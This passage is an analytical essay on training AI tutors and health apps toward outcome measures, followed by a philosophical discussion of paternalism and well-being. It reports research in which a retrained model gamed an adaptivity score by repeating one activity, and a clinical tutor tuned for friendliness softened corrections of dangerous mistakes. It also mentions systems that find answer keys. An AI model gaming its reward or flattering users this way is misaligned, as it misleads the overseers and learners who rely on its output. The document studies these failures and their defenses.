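The researchers first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 learners, and its plans averaged +0.29. They couldn't retrain Gemini, so they used Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and modify. They trained it on 589 of the learners, treating the highest-scoring option for each choice as the correct answer.

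Then 31 people with degrees in education rated plans for 38 of the learners in two rounds, several weeks apart. Gemini's plans for 30 of them had received the lowest adaptivity scores of all, and its plans for the other 8 had received the highest. In the second round, the researchers replaced the 30 low-scoring plans with ones from the retrained model and kept the other 8. The raters did not know about the scores or the replacement.

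| | Adaptivity score | Average expert rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 learners, original plans | +0.05 | 4.46 |
| 30 learners, plans from the retrained model | +0.42 | 3.03 |
| 8 learners, first round | +0.59 | 4.39 |
| 8 learners, same plans in the second round | +0.59 | 4.51 |

The small rise for the unchanged plans could easily be due to chance, so the raters had not simply become stricter. They thought the retrained model's plans were worse because the model had learned to choose the same options for all five activities. It did this for every learner the researchers tried, including 200 who were not in the training.

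When a learning plan's score is the average of its activities' scores, repeating the highest-scoring activity gives the best result. This happens because each activity is scored separately, using the same description of the learner throughout. Suppose that, for a certain learner, practice scores 0.8, explanation scores 0.6 and connecting ideas scores 0.3. A plan with two explanations, two rounds of practice and a final activity that connects the ideas averages (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.62, while five rounds of practice average 0.8. More accurate scores would not solve this, because repeating whichever activity scored highest would still give the highest average. In reality, a learner changes with each activity, and someone who has practiced twice may need something different.

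Averaging also hid a failure to adapt. Before retraining, the model used four kinds of thinking task, but afterwards it gave all 200 new learners the same kind, repeated practice. Its score for choosing the kind of task fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but its scores for the other four choices rose, so its overall score increased from 0.30 to 0.42.

The researchers tried two remedies. When they trained the model in a way that preserved variety, the score rose by at most about a third as much, so most of the original gain had depended on repetition. They also rescored the plans for a learner who makes progress during the sequence. Repeating one option was then usually no longer the best plan, but the retrained model's plans still scored 0.07 higher than the originals, so the new score still did not match the experts' judgments.

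Repetition may not explain the whole fall in ratings. The retrained model also took nearly all of its activity descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases, so they hardly mentioned the learner, and raters could have disliked that too. The raters' comments are separate evidence that the repetition bothered them. When they named the weakest aspect of a plan, 19 to 25% of their comments on the retrained model's plans were about monotony, compared with at most 3% for the originals. Raters who complained of monotony gave an average of 2.2, and the others gave 3.2. Nobody used any of these plans to teach a real learner, so the study shows that the score conflicted with expert opinion, but not which plans learners would have learned more from.

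Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure may be unsafe to optimize. Researchers validate a measure on the behavior of existing systems, but training then moves a system toward whatever scores highest, which may be behavior that no system showed during validation. The measure with a rare 10-point flaw has the same problem, because it is very accurate for nearly every version but inaccurate for the ones a developer would choose.

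The arithmetic supports this conclusion better than the experiment does, because it is doubtful that the adaptivity score was ever valid. Even before the retraining, the score had no clear relationship to the experts' ratings, which were about as high for the lowest-scoring plans as for the highest-scoring ones. The raters may have been too generous for a relationship to show, since 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5. Still, basing a score on respected theories does not show that it tracks good teaching.

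The researchers recommend that anyone who creates an outcome measure should publish an example that would get a perfect score. This takes very little effort, and a developer can do it before any training. Here, the example could have been a plan that repeated the same activity five times, which would have exposed the problem at once.

### A doubtful count of reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system games its own reward. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) argue in *MC-CPO* that this is already visible in records of students using educational software. They counted interactions in which a student answered correctly but the student's recorded mastery did not rise, which they interpret as engagement without real learning. These made up 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform with 72,758 students in the data, and 3.1% on a Chinese mathematics platform.

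A correct answer without a rise in mastery may be ordinary practice. If a platform raises a student's level after every four correct answers, a student who answers four questions correctly and learns exactly what the designers intended would produce three supposed cases of reward hacking. A student at the highest level who reviews old material would produce one with every correct answer. The records also can't show whether a system had learned to exploit a reward, because Olukola and Rahimi did not compare students whose software targeted correct answers with students whose software had a different target. The 26.5% figure comes from 340,988 interactions, about 2% of the 16.2 million on the platform they studied.

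The lower figure for the Chinese platform is probably weak evidence about its students. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the difference to the students' accuracy, which was 83% there and 65% on Junyi. But Junyi recorded changes in mastery itself, while the researchers estimated mastery on the Chinese platform from whether students answered correctly. A correct answer would normally raise that estimate, which leaves few cases to count.

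The researchers also propose a remedy: a tutoring program that can offer a topic only after a student has mastered what comes before it. In simulations based on the two platforms, this rule and some related limits increased students' estimated gains in mastery by 18.3% and 54.0%. Subtracting penalties from the reward made no difference. A firm rule may well be harder to exploit than a penalty, but no real students used the program. For the Chinese platform, the results without the rule also match those from an entirely invented environment in every figure the paper reports for both, so the platform's data may have had little influence on the simulation.

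It is still reasonable to worry that a program rewarded for correct answers could keep giving students questions they can already do. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning students to such a program or to one with a different reward, then giving everyone the same unaided test some weeks later.

### Testing the defenses

A delayed, unaided test is a good defense against tutors that give answers away. In Google's British trial, most of the human tutors' lead over written hints had disappeared by the next unit. But such a test does not prevent all gaming. Chicago's pupils had no AI tutors to help them, but adults changed the answer sheets. A developer can make cheating harder by having outsiders who gain nothing from a good result write new questions and mark the answers.

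Keeping some measures out of training also helps. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tracked how often each plan repeated an option but left this count out of the adaptivity score, and the count revealed the problem while the score was rising. This protection weakens if the developer keeps using the separate measure to choose between versions. After forty such choices, the measure has become a target even though it was never part of the reward. Wahi therefore recommends keeping a final set of tests that is not used in development. Wahi also distinguishes new questions from new judges. New questions can reveal that a system has memorized old answers, but if the same judge marks them, they won't reveal that the system has learned to appeal to that judge. A second judge may reveal this, unless both judges have the same weakness.

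A veto prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting certain failures. He et al. normally reward their clinical tutor with the sum of its scores for things like asking open questions and assessing each student. If a reply contains a serious medical error, unsafe guidance or a badly broken format, a penalty of −15 replaces the whole sum. The penalty applied to 8 to 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. Without the veto, the tutor's safety score fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases and from 8.53 to 7.15 on another, while its teaching scores barely changed.

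These results suggest that the veto worked, but AI models both applied it and graded the finished tutor, so they could have overlooked the same dangers both times. A veto also covers only harms that its designers have thought of. In the ACCORD diabetes trial, for example, a veto on severe hypoglycemia would probably have prevented few of the deaths.

Audits work well against false records. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a test of a method for detecting cheating, in which more than 100 Chicago classrooms were retested in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had identified as likely cheaters. Classrooms chosen at random and those with large gains but no other signs of cheating kept their gains. The audit therefore cleared successful teachers as well as exposing dishonest ones, which a rule that treated every large gain as suspicious could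 not have done.

A health program could audit its results by sending an independent nurse to measure the blood pressure of a random sample of patients. For AI systems, Wahi describes planting a question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives this answer may have found the answer key, so the developer should investigate. But no audit of this kind would have caught the surgeons who avoided very sick patients, because the deaths they reported were real. An auditor would have needed to look for the patients who never had surgery.

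Blind expert reviewers caught the repetitive tutor, but their ratings were much less informative when the plans were all reasonably good. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Their agreement improved after the retraining but was still modest. Expert review may therefore be better at detecting a serious decline than at choosing between two decent tutors. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz suggest including some deliberately poor examples to encourage raters to use more of the scale. A tutor trained to raise experts' ratings might learn to write plans that impress educators whether or not the plans help anyone learn.

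### Going back to satisfaction

Replacing outcome measures with user ratings would not prevent gaming, because satisfaction is also a proxy, and a system can raise it through flattery. When He and colleagues emphasized friendliness or a pleasant tone in the same clinical tutor's reward, the tutor became too agreeable. It sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student made a dangerous medical mistake. The flattering chatbots in Cheng's experiments received higher ratings but made people less willing to apologize.

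Flattery is also harder to detect than a false test score. A second test can show that a pupil never learned the algebra, but a flattered user who is asked for a second rating will probably give another good one. A developer who returns to satisfaction scores will therefore still need outcome measures to check them.

People's opinions are still useful for checking an outcome measure. The experts noticed that the retrained tutor's plans had become worse while its score was improving, and we can trust them partly because nobody had trained the tutor to please them. Users' ratings could serve the same purpose if the developer leaves them out of the reward. Suppose Maya and her classmates begin to rate their tutor much lower while their test scores rise. The tutor may be making them work harder, or it may be drilling them on the questions that happen to be on the test. The developer can't tell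 which from the ratings alone, but the drop is a good reason to read the conversations.

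## Whether an outcome a person does not value can benefit them

The objection from paternalism applies even when nobody has gamed the outcome measure. An honest trial could show that Tom's app lowers his blood pressure, and Tom could still say that this does him no good because he never cared about it. If he is right, the developer has no benefit to weigh against the annoyance of constant reminders.

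Step by step, the argument is:

1. Nothing makes a person's life go better in itself unless that person values it.
2. Tom does not value lower blood pressure.
3. So lower blood pressure does not make Tom's life go better in itself.
4. It does not lead to anything else that makes his life go better either.
5. So lower blood pressure does Tom no good.
6. Only a benefit to Tom could justify interfering with him for his own good.
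7. So nothing justifies interfering with Tom for his own good.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the opening premise, the endorsement constraint. But the argument also depends on the claim that lower blood pressure leads to nothing else Tom cares about, and anyone who knows him can check whether that is true.

### What lower blood pressure protects

Suppose Tom wants to finish restoring an old sailing boat and take his granddaughter out in it. A stroke could leave him unable to use one hand. Treating his high blood pressure makes a stroke less likely, so the treatment is useful to him even if he doesn't care about his blood pressure reading. This is consistent with the endorsement constraint, which restricts only what can be good in itself.

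The benefit may be modest. Suppose the invented risks used earlier, a 2% chance of a stroke each year without a good app and 1.5% with one, stay the same for ten years. The chance of at least one stroke is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, without the app and 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%, with it. So the app would spare about four in every hundred people like Tom a stroke, but Tom would give up ten years of dinners he would have enjoyed more. The developer can truthfully say that the app offers Tom a benefit, even if Tom is right that the benefit isn't worth that sacrifice to him. Tom's complaint is then about what he has to give up, and he can't support it by claiming that there is no benefit at all.

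The usefulness is more obvious for Maya. She may think algebra is dull, but she wants to pass, and being able to solve equations on her own will help her do so. If this is the last mathematics she ever does, much of that usefulness may end when she hands in her paper. The endorsement constraint then matters to the remaining question of whether understanding quadratic equations makes her life any better in itself.

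### Endorsement as a condition or an extra

The best-known statement of the constraint comes from the political philosopher Will Kymlicka. His *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) defended liberals who want the state to stay neutral between ideas of the good life. Their opponents include perfectionists, who think the state may promote ways of living it judges to be better. Kymlicka wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside", a passage quoted in Sládeček's *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (2021). If Kymlicka is right, a policy that bypasses people's beliefs about value can't improve the lives it was meant to improve.

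According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasted two views of what makes a life good. On the additive view, achievements, relationships and experiences have value of their own, and the person's approval adds to it. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin preferred, nothing in itself makes a person's life better unless the person endorses it. His example is a misanthrope whom other people love deeply. The misanthrope thinks their love is worthless, so on the constitutive view it does him no good. By contrast, *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* points out that if an objective-list theory includes friendship, it implies that even a misanthrope who has no friends, and doesn't regret it, has a worse life for lacking them.

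The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished a strong and a weak reading of the endorsement constraint. On the strong reading, an activity has no value for a person who doesn't endorse it, while on the weak reading it has less value than it would if they did.

Suppose an evening with a good novel is worth 10 to a reader who values it, and an evening of game shows is worth 4 to a viewer who values them. Someone makes the viewer read the novel instead, which she thinks is a waste of time. Let k be the fraction of the novel's value that survives without her endorsement, so the evening is worth 10k to her. On the strong reading, k is 0 and she loses 4. If k is 0.6, the evening is worth 6 and she gains 2. Leaving aside her irritation, she benefits whenever k is above 0.4. Hurka therefore argues that only the strong reading supports state neutrality, since on the weak one people can gain from activities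 they didn't choose.

Tom's defenders also need the strong reading, because if health that a person does not endorse keeps even a little of its value, the app can still benefit him apart from the boat.

### Samantha's poem

People who underrate their own achievements are a problem for the strong reading. Sládeček mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who held back masterpieces because they were dissatisfied with them. Their dissatisfaction doesn't make the works worthless, but a work can be great without benefiting its author, so these examples don't settle anything about well-being.

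Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, describes Samantha, who has written an excellent poem. She denies that the poem has any value or improves her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". Arneson thinks the achievement is good for her despite her theory, though she would be better off still if she could take pride in it, as the additive view implies.

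A defender of the constraint could reply that the poem is good for the world but doesn't benefit Samantha. Arneson asks us to compare two lives that are alike except that one contains the poem, and expects most people to judge the life with the poem better for the person living it. Anyone who accepts the constitutive view will probably not share that judgment, so the comparison won't persuade them. Arneson also suggests that the constraint is attractive because people usually get more out of things they value, and it is easy to mistake this psychological fact for a truth about what a benefit is.

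Arneson has a second version of the case for opponents who require only that a person have some positive attitude, however slight, toward a good for it to benefit them. Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy on which attachment to others makes a life worse. She neither endorses nor wants the relationship, and she gets plenty of contentment elsewhere. Arneson finds it implausible that the love has no value for her. Reichlin doubts that the case is possible, because someone with no positive attitude at all toward a loving relationship doesn't love the other person deeply. The poem is the better example, because a person clearly can write a good poem without valuing it.

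Maya could be in a similar position. Suppose that after weeks with a tutor she understands algebra well, but believes, because of something she read, that calculators have made it pointless. An objective-list theorist who includes knowledge on the list would say that understanding algebra is still good for her. Dworkin would say that it can benefit her only through its uses.

Tom is less like Samantha, because he has compared a risk with a pleasure and chosen the pleasure, rather than accepted a foolish theory about health. The poem is strong evidence that poor reasons for dismissing a good don't cancel its value, but it leaves open whether considered reasons might.

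### Wants shaped by deprivation

People who live in extreme poverty or under oppression often stop wanting what they can't have. A landless laborer may hope only for the next meal, and a domestic servant only for a few hours of rest. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. If only what people value can be good for them in itself, then freedom or an education would not be good in itself for someone who has stopped wanting it because of poverty or oppression.

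*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes how this problem helped lead Arneson to give up the desire theory he had held. He first proposed asking what people would want if they thought calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Many would then want more than they do now. But he came to think that an injustice could damage someone so badly that they would still embrace their narrow wishes however clearly they thought. A desire theorist would have to accept that such a person was living a good life if those wishes were satisfied.

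Tom's indifference could have a history like this. Suppose every man in his family died before 60, and he learned as a boy not to plan for old age. He would still say he would rather have his dinners, but his preference would be much weaker evidence of what is good for him. Maya may want only a bare pass because no teacher ever expected more of her. A developer who sees only Tom's refusal, or Maya's request for the finished answer, can't tell whether it comes from such a history or from ordinary taste.

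Assuming that every modest wish comes from deprivation would be just as careless. Sládeček imagines a community that discourages girls from higher education. Some of the girls accept the traditional role without knowing much else, while others understand the alternatives and choose it. He thinks the state may widen the girls' options and argue against the tradition, but that penalizing those who have considered the alternatives and still want the traditional life would undermine their autonomy. A tutor could do something similar for Maya by offering her a harder problem and telling her, if it is true, that she is ready for it, while leaving her free to decline.

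### A good that leaves its owner cold

Someone can agree that Samantha is wrong about her poem and still deny that a thing can be good for a person if it could never mean anything to them. The American philosopher Peter Railton argued that whatever is good in itself for a person must connect with what they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". His requirement is easier to meet than Dworkin's, because Samantha's poem could satisfy it if clearer thinking would let her see something in it, whatever she thinks of it today.

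Many philosophers agree that Railton was right about something, but Fanciullo writes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that there is little consensus on what. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) distinguishes several claims that people conflate. A good might have to fit the person, not alienate them, produce some feeling, or get its status as a good from their own verdict.

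Alwood argues that every theory has to allow some alienation. In his example, John is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God, but he also has ordinary desires, some of which are fulfilled. A desire theorist must say that this benefits him. John sincerely and repeatedly denies it, and may even believe that these things harm him. He is alienated from his own good as the desire theory understands it. Hedonism has the same problem with a man who enjoys his meals but insists that pleasure is worthless. If theories built on people's own desires and feelings allow alienation, it can't be a special defect of objective lists.

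The reply has less force against a theory that gives people the final say on how well their lives go. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the only kind of theory that does this is one on which your life goes well to the extent that you are satisfied with it. He considers this view indistinguishable from a theory about your desires for your life as a whole. If Tom is content with his life, then on this theory it is going well. But a stroke might leave him much less content, so the pills could benefit him even on this theory.

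Alwood favors the version about feeling, which holds that nothing is good for you in itself unless you have some positive feeling about it. Since Tom can't feel his blood pressure fall, the fall is not good for him in itself, although preventing a stroke would still spare him a great deal of misery. Maya's understanding of algebra could be good for her in itself, as long as she enjoys it a little. This view faces the same experience machine objection as hedonism.

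Reichlin disagrees about health, which he considers good in itself even when nobody notices it. He calls something an objective good if most people want it, most who get it welcome it, the satisfaction lasts, people who overlooked it can learn to appreciate it, and they miss it badly once it is gone. Any alienation should therefore usually be temporary, because someone who tries friendship or knowledge will probably come to value it. He accepts that a few reasonable people never will, but holds that the thing is still good.

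His argument from loss is less persuasive for health than for friendship. Someone who falls ill misses being free of pain and being able to work, travel and see friends. These could make health precious even if it were only a means, so the strength of the loss can't show that health is also good in itself. Even if it is, Tom might miss his health terribly after a stroke without missing a reading of 140.

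Predicting that people will come to value a good leaves open when it begins to benefit them. If Maya resents the tutor's questions tonight but is grateful for them in June, do they benefit her from the start, or only from June? And what if she changes her mind again at 40? Dworkin allowed that an interference can benefit people who later endorse it, but only within limits, which *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticizes as arbitrary. Some limit is necessary, since otherwise anyone who could talk people into gratitude could justify almost anything. Sládeček suggests that it is acceptable to influence what people value if there is no manipulation or deceit, so that they can later say they changed their minds in light of new evidence. A tutor could pass this test by showing Maya why the method works, but not by flattering her until she thanks it.

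### What a person would reject on reflection

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* tries to keep what is right on both sides. It proposes that a good on the objective list benefits a particular person unless that person would rationally reject it after reflection. The list still determines which things are good. The person's judgment works only as a filter, and the filter removes a good in just one of four situations:

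| The person's attitude to the good | Does the good still benefit the person? |
|---|---|
| Sees its value and wants it | Yes |
| Sees its value but doesn't much want it, perhaps from inertia | Yes |
| Is indifferent | Yes |
| Judges that it has no value for them | Not if the rejection is rational; otherwise yes |

A rejection is rational in this sense if it doesn't rest on false information, distorted thinking, or something like an adaptive preference or an unexamined prejudice. The standard is meant to be procedural, so it depends on how people reached their view and not on whether their values are correct. If it depended on whether their values are correct, the filter would just give the same results as the list.

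This standard is hard to keep to. Samantha's silly theory fails it because she never examined the theory. If she had studied aesthetics for ten years and still held it, her rejection would seem to pass, and the poem would stop benefiting her even though the theory was just as silly. The proposal also counts the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love as irrational because her philosophy is mistaken, but this judges what she believes, not how she came to believe it. Its defenders admit a large gray area, including people who reject friendship or knowledge because they are thoroughgoing hedonists or nihilists.

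They also concede that their view will rarely differ from a purely objective one about health, basic education and safety, because they think nobody would reject these on reflection. The two views differ mainly over things like family life, art and having children, where thoughtful people disagree about what makes a life meaningful.

Tom's case shows the limits of the filter. He probably wouldn't say that health has no value for him, only that he values his dinners more. So on this view lower blood pressure can benefit him, at least as part of being healthy, but the filter doesn't determine whether that benefit is worth giving up the dinners. Most people who ignore medical advice are probably like Tom. They value health but object to what they would have to give up for it, and a theory based only on whether they value health will miss that objection.

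For Maya, much depends on how the developer describes the goal. She wouldn't reject knowledge on reflection, and she might well agree that some mathematics is worth knowing. She could still see no value in becoming more persistent, which OpenAI's learning measures track. If she is merely indifferent to persistence, and it belongs on the list, then under the proposal an increase in it benefits her. Indifference is common, so the proposal lets developers count many outcomes as benefits to people who don't value them.

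Someone also has to find out what a person would reject on reflection. Suppose 100 students tell a tutor that they see no value in understanding mathematics beyond the exam. With full information and clear thinking, 30 of them would change their minds. A program that classifies 80% of each group correctly will label 24 of those 30 as students who would change their minds, along with 14 of the other 70. More than a third of the students it labels this way (14 of 38) would have stood by their answer.

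In practice the developer couldn't measure that 80%, because nobody has observed a student reflecting with full information and no errors. It could come closer by showing a random sample of the students what the subject leads to and asking them again a month later. But some might change their minds because the presentation was charming. A developer that earns more when outcomes improve also has a reason to classify refusals as confused.

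Checking the possible defects one at a time is easier than predicting what an imaginary, perfectly rational Tom would decide. Tom's doctor can ask him to explain in his own words what the pills do, find out whether he has exaggerated the side effects, and ask again next month in case he was having a bad week. If he has misunderstood something, she can correct it and he can decide again. James Griffin, a philosopher who worked with a desire theory, gave another reason for caution about appealing to idealized versions of people. Even if a fully informed version of you would want you to study quantum physics, on his view making you study it does you no good until you actually want to.

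### From a benefit to a license

Even if objective-list theorists are right that better health is good for Tom whatever he thinks of it, it doesn't follow, as Fletcher noted, that anyone may impose it on him. Arneson, who rejected every version of the endorsement constraint, still distinguished between people's authority over their own lives and the truth of their beliefs about what is good for them. Sládeček also held that it takes a further argument to show that someone else may restrict a person's choices.

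Arneson thought such an argument sometimes succeeds, but he gave reasons for restraint that an objective-list theorist can accept. Autonomy may itself be on the list, in which case forcing another good on someone takes away some of their autonomy. Laws also restrict people who don't need them. And officials who single out people they consider bad at choosing will humiliate them.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that Arneson's appeal to autonomy brings back the endorsement constraint he had rejected. He defines autonomy as pursuing goals that you have adopted after reflective scrutiny, so it can't exist without your endorsement. The paper contrasts this with the view of Joseph Raz, who defined autonomy by mental abilities, a range of options and independence. The objection seems overstated, because endorsement can count as one good among several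 without being required for the others. Under the endorsement constraint, Tom's refusal would remove all the value that health has in itself for him. On Arneson's view, forcing health on Tom would take away some of his autonomy, but the gain in health could still be greater than that loss.

Even if the constraint were true, it would give Tom little protection. His pills may help him keep the boat and the trips with his granddaughter, which he values, so a defender of the constraint could agree that the pills benefit him. The defender would then need another reason to leave him alone. Dworkin had one, because he thought that people should meet the challenge of living well for themselves, and that a life does not go better when others have "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized" it in advance.

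Whether interference is acceptable also depends on who interferes. Sládeček discusses an example of Hurka's in which a philosopher's wife makes him read philosophy when he would rather watch television. He might accept it if she switched off the set, but not if the police did. The difference is that he has given her permission, perhaps without ever saying so, and hasn't given it to the state. It doesn't depend on her knowing more about what is good for him.

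A health app may do only what its user permits. If Tom signed up for help with his pills, he allowed the company to remind him about them. When he tells the app to stop mentioning them, he withdraws that permission, and proving that health is objectively good would not restore it.

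## When pursuing an outcome counts as paternalism

If the app keeps reminding Tom about his pills after he has told it to stop, many people would call it paternalistic. But the app doesn't force him to take the pills, and he can delete it. Whether it is paternalistic depends on how paternalism is defined, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three conditions and their difficulties

The usual starting point is a definition by Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended the constitutive view of a good life). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, he proposes that one party acts paternalistically toward another by doing or omitting something when:

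1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the first party does it without that person's consent;
3. the first party does it only because they believe it will make that person better off, or otherwise serve that person's interests or values.

Gerald Dworkin considers the first condition the trickiest. Threats and lies clearly interfere with a person, and so does withholding information the person has a right to. But suppose a father doubts one child's skill with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. A tutor that won't finish Maya's practice problem raises the same doubt, since nobody owes her the answer unless she has paid for a service that promised it. People who disagree about what users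 have a right to know will therefore disagree about whether a system is paternalistic, even before they ask whether the paternalism is justified.

The second condition does not require the person to object. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot is holding back hasn't agreed to it, and that is enough. But people can consent and still stop relying on their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who kept asking an AI whether their spending, dating or gaming was okay, over about ten to more than 200 exchanges. They often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. Gerald Dworkin's definition doesn't apply to them because they asked for those verdicts, though they gave up more of their own judgment than Tom has.

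The word "only" in the third condition is a problem. A legislature might pass a helmet law both to protect riders and to save hospitals money, and it isn't obvious that the second reason stops the law from being paternalistic. The same question arises for companies, because they almost always have a second reason.

### Hard and soft, means and ends

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge, with no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the man back, by force if necessary, but only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist might still stop him. Tom's doctor takes the soft approach when she checks that he understands what the pills do. If he has passed that check and the app still overrides him, the developer needs to justify hard paternalism.

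Philosophers also distinguish weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their own goals, from strong paternalism, which replaces those goals. "Means paternalism" and "ends paternalism" are clearer names. Making someone wear a seat belt is means paternalism if they care more about safety than convenience. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is ends paternalism if they would rather feel the wind in their hair. Overriding Tom is also ends paternalism, since he understands the risk and prefers his dinners.

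Some cases are hard even though they concern only the means to a person's goal. Late at night, Maya may know that copying the answer will hurt her chances of passing but want to copy it anyway because she is tired. A tutor that stops her serves her goal of passing but overrides an informed choice.

Means and ends are harder to tell apart when people's present wishes conflict with their older values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., who is paralyzed from the neck down after a riding accident. A few days after the accident, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request is overriding his present goal, but for the sake of values he has long held. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism and thinks it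 is easier to justify than imposing society's values on someone, especially if the patient could come to agree by thinking it through. If Mr. R. discusses it at length and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really values.

An AI coach with a long record of Tom's chats could make a similar case, for example, if he once wrote that he would do anything to take his granddaughter sailing. But a company that searches a year of someone's conversations can probably find a sentence to support whatever it already wanted to do. Ben-Moshe would require physicians to keep explaining such decisions to people who can hold them accountable, and there are no such people in a private chat between Tom and an app.

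### A low opinion of someone's judgment

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong put less weight on liberty. Ben-Moshe cites Quong's argument that some paternalistic acts don't limit anyone's liberty. For Quong, paternalism centrally involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance their own interests. Shiffrin holds that the paternalist substitutes their own judgment or agency for the other person's, and she doubts that this has to be for that person's own good. On these accounts, the father's will is plainly paternalistic because he acted on a low opinion of his child's judgment, even though he took nothing that belonged to the child.

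This explains why paternalism can be insulting even when the person loses almost nothing by it. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a sample specification for a language model's behavior that relies on a similar idea, describing withholding help because a person supposedly can't handle it as "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Under this specification, the model should explain any risks of a request that the user may not have considered, then respect the user's choice.

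But a low opinion of someone's judgment can be correct. The Turkish students who practiced with ordinary ChatGPT-style help overestimated what they had learned, and it is hard to see why acting on a well-supported belief is wrong just because the belief is unflattering. A defender of the objection could answer that adults are entitled to run their own lives even when others have evidence that they do it badly. The evidence is also usually about averages, so a trial can show that most students misjudge their learning without showing that Maya does.

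### Six cases

The definitions give different results for systems that developers could easily build:

| Case | Does it meet Gerald Dworkin's conditions? | Does it imply a low opinion of the person's judgment? | Can the person see it? | Can the person avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student switches on a study mode that holds back answers | No, she consents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her school imposes the same mode | Yes, if it does so only for her good and blocks other tools | Usually | Yes | No |
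| A general chatbot silently withholds answers so that users learn | Probably, if users have a right to know | Yes | No | Only if they find out |
| A coach keeps reminding Tom after he says stop | Doubtful, since he can still skip the pills | Yes, if it is meant to change his mind | Yes | By deleting the app |
| An assistant ranks healthy options first without saying so | Doubtful | Often | No | Yes, but they may not think to |
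| A tutor declines to finish a problem and says why | No, if the student can get the answer elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tutor that openly declines to give answers shows the disagreement most clearly. On Gerald Dworkin's definition it isn't paternalistic, because the student loses no liberty. On Quong's account it is as paternalistic as the chatbot that silently withholds answers, because the developers of both think the student would use the answers poorly. Most students would probably mind the silent chatbot much more. Quong could explain this by treating the secrecy as a separate wrong, but that would mean students mainly mind the chatbot's secrecy rather than its paternalism.

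Reminders are difficult for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that a warning label on a cigarette pack interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a single message about Tom's pills is much like that label. The thirtieth message tells him nothing new, and it interferes with his control over his own phone, if not with his choice about the pills. If he had asked for help because he forgets them, the same messages would not imply that his judgment is poor.

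The ranked list is a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that alters behavior without removing any of them. The assistant has to put something first, so ordering the list can't be a problem in itself. According to the encyclopedia, one plausible view is that a hidden influence limits people's autonomy if they would reject it on learning of it, and it would then stop affecting their choice. By this test, the ranking doesn't limit the autonomy of a user who wouldn't mind learning about it, but it may limit the autonomy of a user who wanted the cheapest meals first.

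In four of the six cases, the developer or school has the same target, what the student can do without help. The study mode the student switched on is paternalistic on neither account, while the silent chatbot is probably paternalistic on both. Secrecy makes much of the difference, because people who don't know about something can't object to it or look for help elsewhere. A student might conclude that the problem was too hard for the chatbot. The lack of an alternative also matters, since a school that openly blocks every other tool leaves its students no choice but to comply.

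A system that aims only to please can also be paternalistic. The encyclopedia discusses a doctor who tells a dying patient that he doesn't have a fatal disease, to keep him from becoming depressed. The doctor's target is how the patient feels. A chatbot that hid a worrying blood test from Tom to keep him cheerful would be doing the same, so a developer can't avoid the objection just by giving up outcome targets. Still, an outcome target gives the developer more occasions to go against what users ask for.

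### Children

Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind for that adult's own good has to justify doing so. With children, he thought the people who object to the interference have to justify their objection. A school that imposes a study mode on 14-year-olds therefore needs much less defense than a university that imposes one on adults. The trials in Turkey, Britain and Sierra Leone all took place in secondary schools, where the objection from paternalism is weaker than in adult education.

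The presumption favors people with authority over a child, such as parents and teachers, and a company doesn't acquire that authority by selling software to a school. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a division of control between parents and the company. Parents can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI sets the rules for how ChatGPT responds to teenagers, which are on by default. A notification might save a teenager's life but might also expose one who was confiding about a parent. The reversed presumption doesn't determine how to weigh that benefit against that risk.

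A chatbot often can't tell how old its user is. If it treats everyone who might be 15 as a child, it will also restrict many adults, who can reasonably demand a justification.

### Who is the paternalist?

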